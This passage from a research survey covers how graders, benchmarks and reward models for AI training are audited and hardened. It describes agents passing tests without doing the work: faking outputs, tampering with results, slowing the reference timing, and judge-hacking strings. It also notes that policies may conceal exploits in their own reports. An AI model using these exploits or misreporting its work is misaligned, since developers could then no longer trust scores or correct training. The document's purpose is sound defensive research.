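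Frame conditions are easy to overlook because a postcondition covers only a few records, while a frame condition covers everything else in the database. Comparing the entire final state with the expected one, as τ-bench does, covers them all and would catch a duplicate request automatically. This works less well when a task has several acceptable outcomes or when fields such as timestamps vary between correct runs. It also wouldn't catch the silent agent, which passed τ-bench tasks by changing nothing.

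A run that sends a duplicate payment request earns the same reward as a correct run, so training on these graders would neither encourage nor discourage duplicates. Agents sent the same call twice in 29 of 249 AppWorld runs from 2024 that created a payment request. All 29 runs failed, 9 of them at least partly because they were on other AppWorld tasks whose graders count the requests. At least three published training methods use a set of tasks that includes the dinner template, but nobody has checked whether their models learned to send duplicates.

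### Faulty patches for SWE-bench

Simple replacement rules rarely produce the kind of mistake an AI model makes when repairing a large program. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to write mutants for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects. The developers who made the original repairs wrote each task's tests to check one particular patch. One task, for example, involves passing a database password to a program that accepts only text. The tests use only passwords that are already text, so 25 patches from AI agents passed even though they didn't convert other kinds of value to text.

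The researchers first had GPT-5 write additional tests, including tests for lines that the repair affects but the existing tests never run. They then used mutants to find what was still missing:

1. The model writes up to two patches per task that look plausible and pass the original tests, but contain a subtle fault.
2. Three language-model votes decide whether each patch concerns the reported problem and whether it is equivalent to the correct repair.
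3. If a faulty patch passes the expanded tests, the model writes a new test to reject it.
4. If an equivalent patch fails them, the model loosens the test responsible.

The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones. The patches came from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

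These patches were real attempts by agents, not mutants, so the result supports the idea that planted faults can lead to tests that catch real mistakes. However, mutation accounts for only part of the drop in the agents' scores. The first new tests, written before any mutants existed, lowered scores by 10.34 percentage points on average. Targeting lines that no test had run increased the drop to 11.30 points, and using the mutants increased it to 14.56.

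The 19.78% also depends on the new tests being right. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 where the new tests required details of the reference repair that a correct patch might not share. They corrected those tests before calculating the final results. Excluding all rejections from those tasks would still leave 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%. The researchers also classified 100 rejected patches by type of mistake, finding 47 logic errors and 35 incomplete repairs, but they did not blindly check whether each patch was wrong.

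Harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the best agent had solved only 45.89%, the same method lowered scores by an average of 16.46 points.

### How far to trust a model's labels

SWE-ABS uses a language model's judgment instead of a witness to decide whether a mutant is faulty or equivalent. The model's labels matched human labels on 98 of 100 mutants, but with a sample that small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be as low as 93%. Overall agreement can also hide one-sided errors. If 90 of 100 mutants are faulty, a judge that calls every mutant faulty will agree with people 90% of the time while mislabeling all 10 equivalent mutants.

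Other studies have measured the two kinds of error separately. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a detector that found only 47% of equivalent mutants. Of the mutants it flagged, 79% were equivalent. Even these figures may overstate the detector's ability, because 61% of the equivalent mutants differed from the original only by a comment. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) found that the best language model tested, StarCoder, caught 74% of equivalent mutants in C programs, while an older machine-learning method caught 84% but raised more false alarms. StarCoder dates from 2023, so current models may do better.

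Errors of this size can change a score by several percentage points. Suppose 200 of 1,000 mutants are equivalent, and the grader accepts those and rejects 640 of the other 800, for a true score of 80%. A detector as accurate as Meta's would remove 94 of the equivalent mutants and about 25 of the faulty ones, leaving about 881. The calculated score would then be about 620/881, or 70%.

Wrong labels have worse consequences when they determine what the grader should accept. If a model labels a correct alternative as faulty, the next step is to write a test that rejects it. A developer can prevent some of this by running the code and requiring an input on which the mutant and the reference give different results before adding a test.

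But a mutant can behave differently and still be correct, as the harmless differences in Rajan's audit showed. A kernel has to match a mathematical formula, so any difference beyond rounding is a fault. There may be several acceptable ways to repair a large program, in which case someone still has to decide whether the task permits the difference.

### What the score measures

A mutation score measures how well a grader detects planted faults. A score of 98% does not mean that the grader accepts 2% of wrong solutions, because the wrong solutions a model produces may be nothing like the mutants. Du and colleagues use the score only to compare checks and to show that a check misses particular faults, not to certify that a kernel is correct.

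The score also means less once developers have used the same mutants to improve the grader. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested a grader for tasks generated from scientific software. The grader rejected all 28,808 faulty outputs in a set that the developers had also used to adjust it. After they stopped changing it, it accepted 3 of 800 new faulty outputs and rejected 6 of 400 new correct ones. People who didn't know the grader's verdicts reviewed 200 of these new cases, and in their review its false-acceptance and false-rejection rates were both 2%.

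There is some evidence that planted faults resemble honest mistakes. Du and colleagues had a language model write fast kernels for 60 problems, and three were wrong. One didn't compile, and the other two had kinds of faults that the mutation rules already covered. Two examples are too few to establish much, but they fit the assumption that an author who tries to solve the task usually gets close to a correct solution.

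A policy trained to raise its score may not be trying to solve the task. The patch in Rajan's audit that worked only for the file names in the tests was not a correct repair with a small error, and a submission that changes the reported test results is even less like one. Abrich's audit deliberately excludes such tampering, and none of the rules in the kernel study describes it. A grader could therefore reject every mutant in any of these studies and still give full marks to a program that tampers with the grading.

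A tester can add mutants for known exploits, such as returning a constant or recognizing the test inputs. To find unknown exploits, it makes more sense to have an agent attack the grader directly, as researchers have done with KernelBench.

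## Automated search for exploits in program-based graders

An attacking agent gets the same task as any other agent, plus an instruction to pass the grader without doing the work. It can read files and run commands, and the grader scores the result as usual. If the score is high but the work is undone, the run proves that the grader has a flaw, and anyone can replay the run to check. A model that only reads the grader's code and reports suspicious lines provides weaker evidence, because some of those lines will be harmless.

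Showing that the agent has not done the work is harder, especially when the attack targets a single task that the agent might have solved by accident.

### One exploit for a whole benchmark

BenchJack, the auditor that Wang and colleagues built, avoids this difficulty by attacking an entire benchmark at once. It gives a coding agent (Anthropic's Claude Code in their experiments) the benchmark's code and takes it through three stages:

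1. **Reconnaissance.** The agent finds the scoring code, the task files and the environment in which a tested agent would run. It then maps every point where something that the tested agent controls reaches the grader.
2. **Flaw scan.** The agent looks for eight classes of flaw, with some help from ordinary code-scanning tools. It records where each flaw is, which tasks it affects and how severe it is.
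3. **Exploit construction.** The agent writes an exploit, runs it and improves it until it passes as many tasks as possible. It then checks that the exploit would work in a legitimate run, with no changes to the benchmark beforehand.

The classes come from a review of previously reported exploits. The last column of the table shows the number of benchmarks whose main exploit relied on each class.

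| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation failure | The tested agent and the grader share an environment | 4 |
| Answers shipped with the test | The tested agent can reach the reference answers | 2 |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs text that the tested agent wrote | 2 |
| Prompt injection | An LLM judge can mistake part of an answer for instructions | 0 |
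| Weak string matching | The grader accepts answers that merely contain the right text | 1 |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The grader skips a check or passes a task by default | 1 |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader believes results that the tested agent could have altered | 4 |
| Excessive permissions | The tested agent has access that the task doesn't require | 0 |

Wang and colleagues audited ten benchmarks of software engineering, web browsing and other computer work. BenchJack's exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. On AgentBench, the score stayed below 90% because the tasks were too varied for one exploit, although the exploit passed every database task. Because the exploits didn't attempt the work, nobody had to judge whether each pass was deserved.

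BenchJack also reported 219 separate flaws. This count is weaker evidence than the scores, because not every flaw has a working exploit. It is also a poor measure of how exploitable a benchmark is, because most of the flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, and one flaw that affects every task does more damage than dozens that affect one task each.

The researchers then had another coding agent patch the benchmarks and ran BenchJack again. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. On those four (AgentBench, SWE-bench Pro, WebArena and OSWorld), up to three rounds of patching reduced the share to below 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after one round. Wang and colleagues blame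 designs that run the agent and the grader in the same environment, a flaw that patching the code can't fix.

The loop as described does not check whether a patched benchmark still accepts correct work, even though a benchmark that rejected everything would also have no exploitable tasks.

### Exploits for individual tasks

A grader can be well isolated and still have tests that check too little. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected exploits of such tests. They took 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks in which an agent works in a computer's terminal, for example to configure a service or train a model. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 attacked the tasks without seeing the graders' code. More than 40,000 attempts produced 395 candidate tasks, and a second round of attacks confirmed that 331 of them were exploitable.

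The dataset contains 3,632 successful exploits, in overlapping categories. In 2,243 of them the agent submitted something that passed the tests but contained no real logic, and in 1,071 it made up the expected output. Only 428 involved replacing or altering the system's own programs and libraries. One task asked for a virtual display with three screen resolutions. The grader checked the names of installed packages, a list of running processes and the output of a program that the agent could replace, none of which showed that a display existed. Agents found three independent ways to pass, so fixing any one check would have left other ways to pass.

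As in Rajan's audit, agents told to cheat sometimes solved the task anyway. Of the 4,848 attacks that passed the graders, an LLM judge classified 1,216 as honest solutions, and 1,027 of those came from Claude Opus 4.6.

A task is hackable if an agent can get full marks without doing it. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal et al., 2026) reports 323 hackable tasks out of 1,968. The latest figure, from *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong et al., 2026), is 409 out of 1,860, or 22%. The total fell because 108 tasks appear in more than one benchmark and the earlier count included them twice.

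None of the papers explains the rise from 323 to 409. Both counts include 238 tasks from SETA, a large collection of automatically generated tasks, so the whole increase comes from the other four benchmarks, whose combined count rose from 85 to 171. Double counting can't explain this, since Terminal Wrench's figures for those four benchmarks add up to only 107 even with the overlaps. Both papers report the same 3,632 exploits, which suggests that the researchers reclassified old runs instead of attacking more tasks. For Terminal Bench 2.0, the count rose from 13 to 47 of 89 tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) reports that a later version, 2.1, revises 28 of the 89.

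### Attacker, repairer and solver

Zhong and colleagues wanted to repair graders automatically without making them reject correct work. Their method alternates three agents:

1. The solver attempts the original task up to four times. The researchers exclude tasks that it can't solve.
2. The attacker gets up to three attempts to earn full marks without doing the work, with notes on its earlier failures.
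3. The repairer studies the successful attack and changes the grader to reject it. If the repairer concludes that the attacker really solved the task, it can say so and leave the grader alone.
4. The solver attempts the task honestly under the changed grader. If it passes, the change stays. If it fails, the repairer tries again with a record of what went wrong.
5. The loop returns to step 2 and ends when three attacks in a row fail or after ten rounds.

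Without the solver, the repairer could succeed by making the grader reject almost everything. Something like this happened on KernelBench, the benchmark of GPU programs whose official check missed about 17% of planted faults. The researchers had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution to save computing time.

They tested the repaired grader on one matrix-multiplication task. They collected 15 KernelBench exploits from public reports and had Gemini 3.1 Pro make 133 attempts to carry them out. The grader's *attack success rate*, the share of deliberate attempts that earn the target score without doing the task, fell from 62% to 0%. However, the finished grader also rejected every honest solution.

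One reason was that the repairs had blocked a standard function for compiling custom GPU code. The example solution in the task's instructions uses this function, but the reference solution doesn't, so it kept passing and nobody noticed the problem. The researchers then showed a model an honest solution that the grader had rejected and asked for the smallest change to the grader that would let it pass. The model relaxed two checks. The table gives results for Gemini 3.1 Pro before and after this correction.

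| Grader | Known exploits that succeed | Attacks without hints that succeed | Honest solutions accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Round 5 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 5, corrected | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Final round | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Final round, corrected | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The round 5 grader looked almost perfectly secure only because it rejected nearly everything. Once it accepted honest work again, most attacks without hints succeeded too. An attack success rate therefore means little unless researchers also report how much honest work the grader accepts.

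Zhong and colleagues used a real solver on 77 Terminal Bench tasks. The success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks fell from 39% to 17% without hints and from 50% to 39% with descriptions of known exploits. The success rate of honest solving still fell, from 76% to 65%. A solver that passes shows only that the tests accept one valid solution. In one debugging task, for example, the repairer added a test that compared the program's gradients with a reference, which also rejected valid solutions that had added regularization.

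Some flaws cannot be fixed by changing the grader. One task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but in the test environment the result looks exactly like an ordinary deletion.

### Letting a weaker model read the grader

Developers want graders to withstand models that don't exist yet, but they can only test graders against the models they have. Zhong and colleagues compensated by letting the attacker in the loop read the grader's source code, so it could look for what each check misses instead of guessing what the grader checks. Repairing a flaw found this way also protects against a stronger model that might have found it by guessing.

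KernelBench calculates speedup by dividing the reference program's running time by the submission's. Attackers with the source code noticed that they could interfere with the reference's time instead of speeding up their own programs, and two of them did. None of 49 attempts without the source code used this exploit.

The attacker and repairer both ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a weaker model than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The repairs also held against Claude Opus 4.7, whose success rate on KernelBench without hints fell from 61% to 0%. Letting repairers on different tasks share fixes to common grading code also helped. The final grader for the matrix-multiplication task contained fixes from 13 other tasks and none of its own.

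The attacker's access to the source code made the biggest difference to the success of known exploits on Terminal Bench. These exploits succeeded in 52% of attempts before any repairs. The rate fell to 40% after repairs by a loop whose attacker could read the source code, but rose to 56% when the loop's attacker couldn't read it.

The zeros on KernelBench warrant caution for two reasons. First, the researchers generated the attacks once and rescored them against each version of the grader, so no attacker could adapt to the repairs. A policy in training gets a reward after every attempt and can adapt over thousands of them. Second, the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the reported speedup was at least 12-fold. A trick that produced a fake 5-fold speedup would not have counted, though in training it would still receive a higher reward than most legitimate programs.

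### Separating the grader first

The October 2026 successor by Zeng and colleagues begins by moving the grader into a separate environment. Only files on a list of expected outputs can cross over from the agent's side, and the repairer can shorten this list as well as change the grader. Each repair then has to pass three checks:

- A language model reviews the change and blocks it if it weakens or hides tests or alters what the task requires.
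- A collection of known honest solutions must still pass.
- A new solver, which sees neither the reference solution nor the grader's source, must solve the task.

GPT-5.6-Luna ran the loop for up to 15 rounds on Terminal Bench, and three stronger models then tested the results on 102 tasks. Claude Opus 5, the most successful attacker of the three, made three attempts per task in each condition. The table shows the percentage of its attempts that succeeded.

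| Grader | Honest solving | Attack without source | Attack with known exploits | Attack with source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| Separated | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| After 2 rounds | 92.8 | 18.3 | 10.5 | 76.8 |
| After 5 rounds | 91.8 | 13.1 | 7.2 | 72.9 |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |

Honest solving hardly declined, a clear improvement on the June results. Separation alone produced more than two thirds of the drop for attackers without the source, but it barely hindered attackers who had the source. Only the later repairs hindered that second group much, and it still succeeded in most attempts after 15 rounds.

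Once the grader was separate, Opus 5 succeeded less often with descriptions of known exploits than with no hints, probably because those exploits no longer worked. Resistance to published exploits is therefore weak evidence of resistance to new ones, which also makes the June result of 62% to 0% less impressive. Zeng and colleagues repeated the KernelBench experiment on 53 tasks, this time with the source available to the strong attackers as well. Opus 5's success rate fell from 93.1% to 0% without the source, but only from 98.1% to 81.1% with it.

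On Terminal Bench, the remaining successes without the source were concentrated in a few tasks. Opus 5 succeeded in 37 of 306 attempts. All 37 were on the same 18 tasks, where about two thirds of its attempts worked. A developer could drop those tasks or repair them by hand. With the source, 73 of the 102 tasks still had at least one successful attack.

A policy in training normally can't read the grader, so the 12.1% measured without the source describes its situation better than the 63.1% measured with it. But a policy that gets rewards over many attempts can learn some of what it would have learned from reading the source. The 102 tasks were also selected because GPT-5.6-Luna could both solve and exploit them. Results were worse on 155 tasks from SETA, whose automatically generated tasks are meant for training. On those tasks, Opus 5's exploit success rate without the source fell from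 90.1% to 35.1%, and its honest solve rate fell from 95.3% to 90.3%.

Zeng and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. When the attacker in the loop couldn't read the source, Opus 5's final success rate without the source was 25.8% instead of 12.1%, which supports showing the source to the weaker model. Removing all three checks on repairs lowered honest solving to 71.2%. Removing only the known solutions lowered it to 87.6%, and removing only the new solver left it at 91.5%.

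In this experiment, the stored solutions protected honest work more than the new solver did. The solver is still useful, partly because earlier solver runs supplied many of the stored solutions. In an image-classification task, one repair passed all 11 stored solutions but left out a file that a valid new solution needed. After the new solver failed, the repairer added the file back.

### Repairing once or repeatedly

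It takes fewer resources to collect many attacks on the original grader and then fix all the flaws they reveal at once. Zeng and colleagues tried this on the same 102 tasks, collecting up to 15 successful attacks per task in at most 45 attempts.

| Method | Honest solving | Attack without source | Attack with source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One repair, with checks | 93.8 | 24.5 | 83.3 |
| One repair, no checks | 83.0 | 18.6 | 72.5 |
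| Repeated repairs, with checks | 91.2 | 12.1 | 63.1 |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the repeated repairs cost $153 in model usage and the single repair cost $25. But the repeated repairs were already doing better after two rounds, which allow at most six attack attempts per task. Success rates at that point were 18.3% without the source and 76.8% with it. The extra computing therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

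Repeated attacks help because each repair adds code that may have its own flaws. One Terminal Bench task asks for a repair to Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. Both methods gave the grader its own tests. In the loop, the next attacker discovered that these tests relied on a helper function that the submission could alter, and later repairs removed the dependence. The single repair had the same weakness, but that method included no further attack to find it. Opus 5, given the source code, then beat the grader from the single repair in all three attempts and the grader from the loop in none.

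### Who decides what counts as an exploit

When an attack targets a single task, someone has to decide whether a passing run was an exploit or an honest solution. These studies leave most of these decisions to a language model. If the model labels an exploit as honest, the flaw stays in the grader. The June loop counts a task as robust once the repairer has labeled attacks as honest three rounds in a row. If the model labels honest work as an exploit, the repairer tries to block a correct solution, and only the later checks can stop it.

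Zhong and colleagues inspected the first 49 tasks where the judge had flagged an exploit and found no false alarms. But the 49 weren't a random sample, and the inspection couldn't reveal exploits that the judge had missed. The conclusions don't depend on small differences in judging. The June figures for attacks without hints on Terminal Bench, which count every pass as an exploit, fell from 39% to 17%. When a judge removed the honest solutions, the fall was from 32% to 13%.

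Judges also rely on what the attacker writes about its own actions. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how suspicious each run looked. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, it caught 82% of exploits when given the attacker's commentary, but only 44% when given just the actions and their results. An attacker instructed to find exploits has little reason to hide them, but a policy that learned the same exploit in training might describe it as ordinary work or not mention it.

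Checking whether a fix to a grader works may be even harder. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block exploits of software-repair tasks, and 61.9% of the tests rejected the correct solution. After Rajan discarded those tests, a language-model judge approved others, and 16 of the 42 verdicts that could be checked by running the code were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and newer models may write better tests. Developers don't need to rely on a judge here, because they can run each new test on both the correct solution and the exploit.

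### When the search finds nothing

The loop labels a grader "robust" when the attacker runs out of attempts, which Zeng and colleagues acknowledge is no guarantee of security. In one KernelBench task, which was to write a fast way to average numbers, the loop made five repairs and stopped after three failed attacks. Opus 5 then found another exploit. The grader timed only work done on the GPU, so it didn't count work that a submission did elsewhere.

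Three failed attempts are weak evidence that a grader is secure, even against the same attacker. An attacker that finds a certain exploit in 20% of its attempts will miss it three times in a row with probability 0.8³, or about 51%. More attempts are affordable, since the whole loop cost about $1.45 per Terminal Bench task in recorded model usage.

Using a different method can help more than repeating the same search. Rajan reports that attacking agents passed none of 61 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific work, but that altering the reference solutions' outputs exposed loose checks the attacks had missed. An auditor can also be tested on known flaws. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* plants such flaws in 89 tasks to measure how often agents exploit them. Running an auditor on tasks like these would show how many of the planted flaws it misses, but not how well it finds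 kinds of flaw that nobody thought to plant.

A search before training also can't use what the policy will learn later. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue that some flaws become apparent only as the policy improves, so they repair graders during training. They tested this on a small model that had already seen examples of cheating. Over the whole run, exploits made up 0.06% of its attempts with repairs and 36.9% without. In the unrepaired run, exploitation stayed rare for the first 50 of 160 training steps and then rose sharply, so a developer who looked only at the early model would have seen little wrong.

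## Adversarial optimization against reward models and LLM judges

An agent attacking a program can read the source code to find a check that is too weak. A reward model's scores come from millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from the weights which bad responses will score high. A tester has to find those responses by trying inputs and looking at the scores.

It is also harder to show that a high-scoring response is bad. A reward model typically scores qualities such as helpfulness, for which no input proves a response wrong. The intended score is the one a careful person would give, and testers have to estimate it. Some pay people to compare responses. Others use a larger reward model or an LLM judge instead, or use mathematics problems whose answers they know but the grader doesn't see.

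### Four levels of pressure

The methods differ in how hard they push the score upward.

| Method | What the tester needs | What it can find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed edits | Scores | Faults that somebody thought of |
| Best-of-n sampling | Scores and a policy | Bad responses that the policy already writes now and then |
| Gradient search over tokens | The grader's weights | Strings that raise the score, usually unnatural ones |
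| Training an adversary | Scores and much more computing | Responses that the original policy would almost never write |

In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) used fixed edits to build a test of 1,203 pairs. Each pair has a good response and a version with one fault, such as a made-up authority, a missing step of reasoning or a deleted caveat. For the legal and policy questions, lawyers wrote or revised the good responses, a language model added the faults while keeping the length similar, and law students reviewed the pairs.

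Eight open reward models scored the good response higher in 68% to 84% of the test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the results behind these averages were much worse. When the fault was a deleted caveat, one 3-billion-parameter model scored the good response higher only 21% of the time, so training a policy on it would tend to reward dropping caveats. Larger models weren't reliably better. A 20-billion-parameter model averaged 80%, while a 3-billion-parameter model from another family averaged 83%.

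### Measuring overoptimization

In best-of-n sampling, the tester samples n responses from a policy and keeps the one that scores highest. Raising n optimizes harder against the reward model without any training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used both this method and reinforcement learning to measure how much one can optimize against a reward model before the responses get worse.

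Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for pairs of responses, then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

They measured how far the policy had moved by its *KL divergence* from the starting policy. This is the average, over the responses the new policy writes, of the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each response has become. The unit is the nat. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n−1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 responses moves the policy 5.9 nats and choosing the best of 60,000 moves it 10.0. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores fitted these curves:

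best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and the method, and the starting policy scores zero. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. The second returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. The proxy score keeps rising while the true score falls, so it doesn't reveal the decline. The researchers chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results up to 60,000.

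Larger proxies and more preference data delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly did better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the same proxy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

These models were all from the GPT-3 generation, but later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used written scoring criteria for the reward and tested the policy on medical questions unlike its training data. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

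One remedy is to collect new preferences on the trained policy's responses, retrain the reward model and then train the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with small models. Overoptimization decreased each round, but the gains faded after three rounds and some overoptimization remained after four. The best results came from pooling the preference data of all rounds and restarting the policy from the original model. Policies trained further from an overoptimized one had trouble recovering.

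Performance doesn't always improve first. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on grade-school arithmetic against LLM judges that saw no reference answers. With a 1-billion-parameter judge, the smaller model's acceptance rate rose from 62% to 100% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, its acceptance rate rose from 47% to 58% and its accuracy stayed at 33%. Average accuracy didn't rise by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 pairings of model and judge. The larger model improved by about 5 points when Wang rewarded it for correct answers instead, so for that model the problem was the judge, not the training method.

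A developer can run best-of-n before any training if they have some estimate of the intended score. But a sample of 1,000 responses will probably miss an exploit that the policy produces once in a million responses.

### Steering each word

A tester can search further by steering the text while the policy writes it. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, did this with *reward-guided decoding*. To find bad responses that score high, they trained a policy on reversed preferences so that it would write bad responses. They then chose each next token from the policy's most probable ones by the reward model's score, with a bonus for fluent text. To find good responses that score low, they used a normally trained policy and minimized the score instead.

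The method avoids judging every response separately, since the policy's training is supposed to determine whether its responses are good or bad. But steering could turn a bad response into a good one, so the researchers had two language models check a sample. The method found more wrongly scored good responses than random edits or prompted rewrites did. For bad responses, those simpler methods worked about as well.

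They then added corrected examples based on 5% of the original pairs and retrained the reward model, which became more robust on average to padding, repetition and misspelling. Its accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the drops amount to about 3 and 9 pairs, too few to show a real loss.

### Three tests of process reward models

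A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models for mathematics from the Skywork and Qwen families at three levels of pressure.

Fixed edits that reworded a solution, or made it longer or shorter, hardly changed the scores. Edits that made the solution wrong often lowered the scores, but not consistently. An unfounded assumption lowered the Qwen model's score by 0.78 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the Skywork model's by only 0.15. The researchers also paired solutions with unrelated questions. They write that Skywork reliably penalized this and Qwen mostly missed it, but their summary table shows a larger average drop for Qwen, so it is unclear which model handled it better.

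Next, they used gradient search to look for up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions when added to them. The search starts with a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position. It uses the grader's gradients to adjust those probabilities to raise the score, and a growing penalty on uncertainty forces the search to choose a single token for each position.

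**Training.** Finally, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on problems from AIME, a difficult high-school competition, using only the process reward model's score.

| Grader | Score without added tokens | Score with 100 added tokens | Reward after training | Accuracy after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork, 1.5B | 0.24 | 0.95 | Above 0.8 | 4% at most |
| Skywork, 7B | 0.29 | 0.35 | Not trained | Not trained |
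| Qwen, 7B | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.0 | 0% |

(The study's abstract combines the two training runs as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%.)

The small Skywork model failed both tests. The added tokens were mostly connecting words and formatting, and they also raised its scores on eight solutions from the following year's competition from 0.31 to 0.92. To see what the trained policy had learned, the researchers reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.64 to 0.47, compared with 0.25 for the untrained policy, so 43% of the gain came from style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but better mathematics can't explain most of it, because accuracy stayed near zero.

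Every string the gradient search found for the Qwen model scored lower than adding nothing, which suggested the model was safe. But within 100 training steps, the policy was getting full reward for a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. The grader checks for the first wrong step and gives a solution the score of its worst step, so a sentence that makes no mathematical claim gets full reward because it contains no wrong step.

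The two results are compatible because the search could only add tokens to a flawed solution. The flawed steps stayed in and kept the minimum low, whereas a policy in training can leave them out. A test that can't change everything the policy can change may therefore miss the easiest exploit. Here, a much simpler test would have found it, because the announcement is a constant answer that a tester can write by hand.

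The policy could solve at most about one problem in 30, so honest attempts were a weak alternative to exploiting the graders. A stronger policy might have made more progress before exploiting either one.

### Training an adversary with Adv-RM

A tester can train a policy specifically to find bad responses that score high. It is difficult to reward the policy for bad responses without having a person read every one. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses a second reward model for this, in a method called Adv-RM.

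Let R₁ be the score from the reward model under attack and R₂ the score from the second model, both scaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For each prompt, the threshold T is the average R₁ of the starting policy's responses. The adversary's reward is

R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T,

and otherwise R₁ minus a constant large enough to make failing the threshold worse than passing it. The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ. The table uses λ = 10 and T = 0.

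| Response | R₁ | R₂ | Adversary's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both models score it high | 2 | 2 | −18 |
| Both score it about average | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only the target scores it above average | 0.5 | −2 | 20.5 |
| Both score it low | −1 | −3 | Lower than any of the above |

Rewarding only the size of the disagreement would work less well. Scores of 6 and 3 differ as much as scores of 1 and −2, but in the first case both models score the response highly, and it may well be good. The large λ pushes the adversary toward responses with a low R₂, and the threshold keeps it from writing text that both models score low. In the controlled experiment described below, the attack succeeded 93% of the time under a strict criterion, but only 16% of the time with equal weights and never without the threshold.

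#### When disagreement signals low quality

The method assumes that a response is probably bad if the two models disagree about it. To test this, Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models that differed only in random seed, using the same data labeled by a gold model. Disagreement had almost no correlation with gold score for ordinary responses (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation for the adversary's responses (−0.70).

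Two models trained on the same data score each response slightly differently because of chance in training, and these small differences are unrelated to quality. A large difference usually means that the data gave both models little guidance about that kind of response. Responses unlike anything in the data are often bad, particularly when an adversary has searched for ones that the second model scores low. Selecting for low scores probably accounts for part of the −0.70, because the second model's score is itself an estimate of quality.

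A common defense is to subtract the disagreement among several reward models from the reward during training. The models disagree little on most responses in ordinary training, so the subtraction mainly adds noise.

#### How often the attack succeeded

In the controlled experiment, an attack succeeded if the target scored the adversary's response above an ordinary one and the gold model scored it below. Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 prompts that the adversary had not trained on. For comparison, the researchers trained a policy in the usual way for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. Its responses met the criterion on about 8% of prompts, and many of them were still good apart from quirks such as too much formatting.

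They then attacked three large reward models that were among the best at the time. The table shows how often each kind of judge agreed that the higher-scoring response was worse.

| Reward model attacked | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork, 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The paper summarizes these results as success rates above 80%, which is slightly too high for the largest model. The middle row shows that the measured success rate depends heavily on how the intended score is estimated. Llama 405B's judgments would suggest that most attacks on the 70B model failed, but human judges found that most succeeded. The human judges assessed about 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced them.

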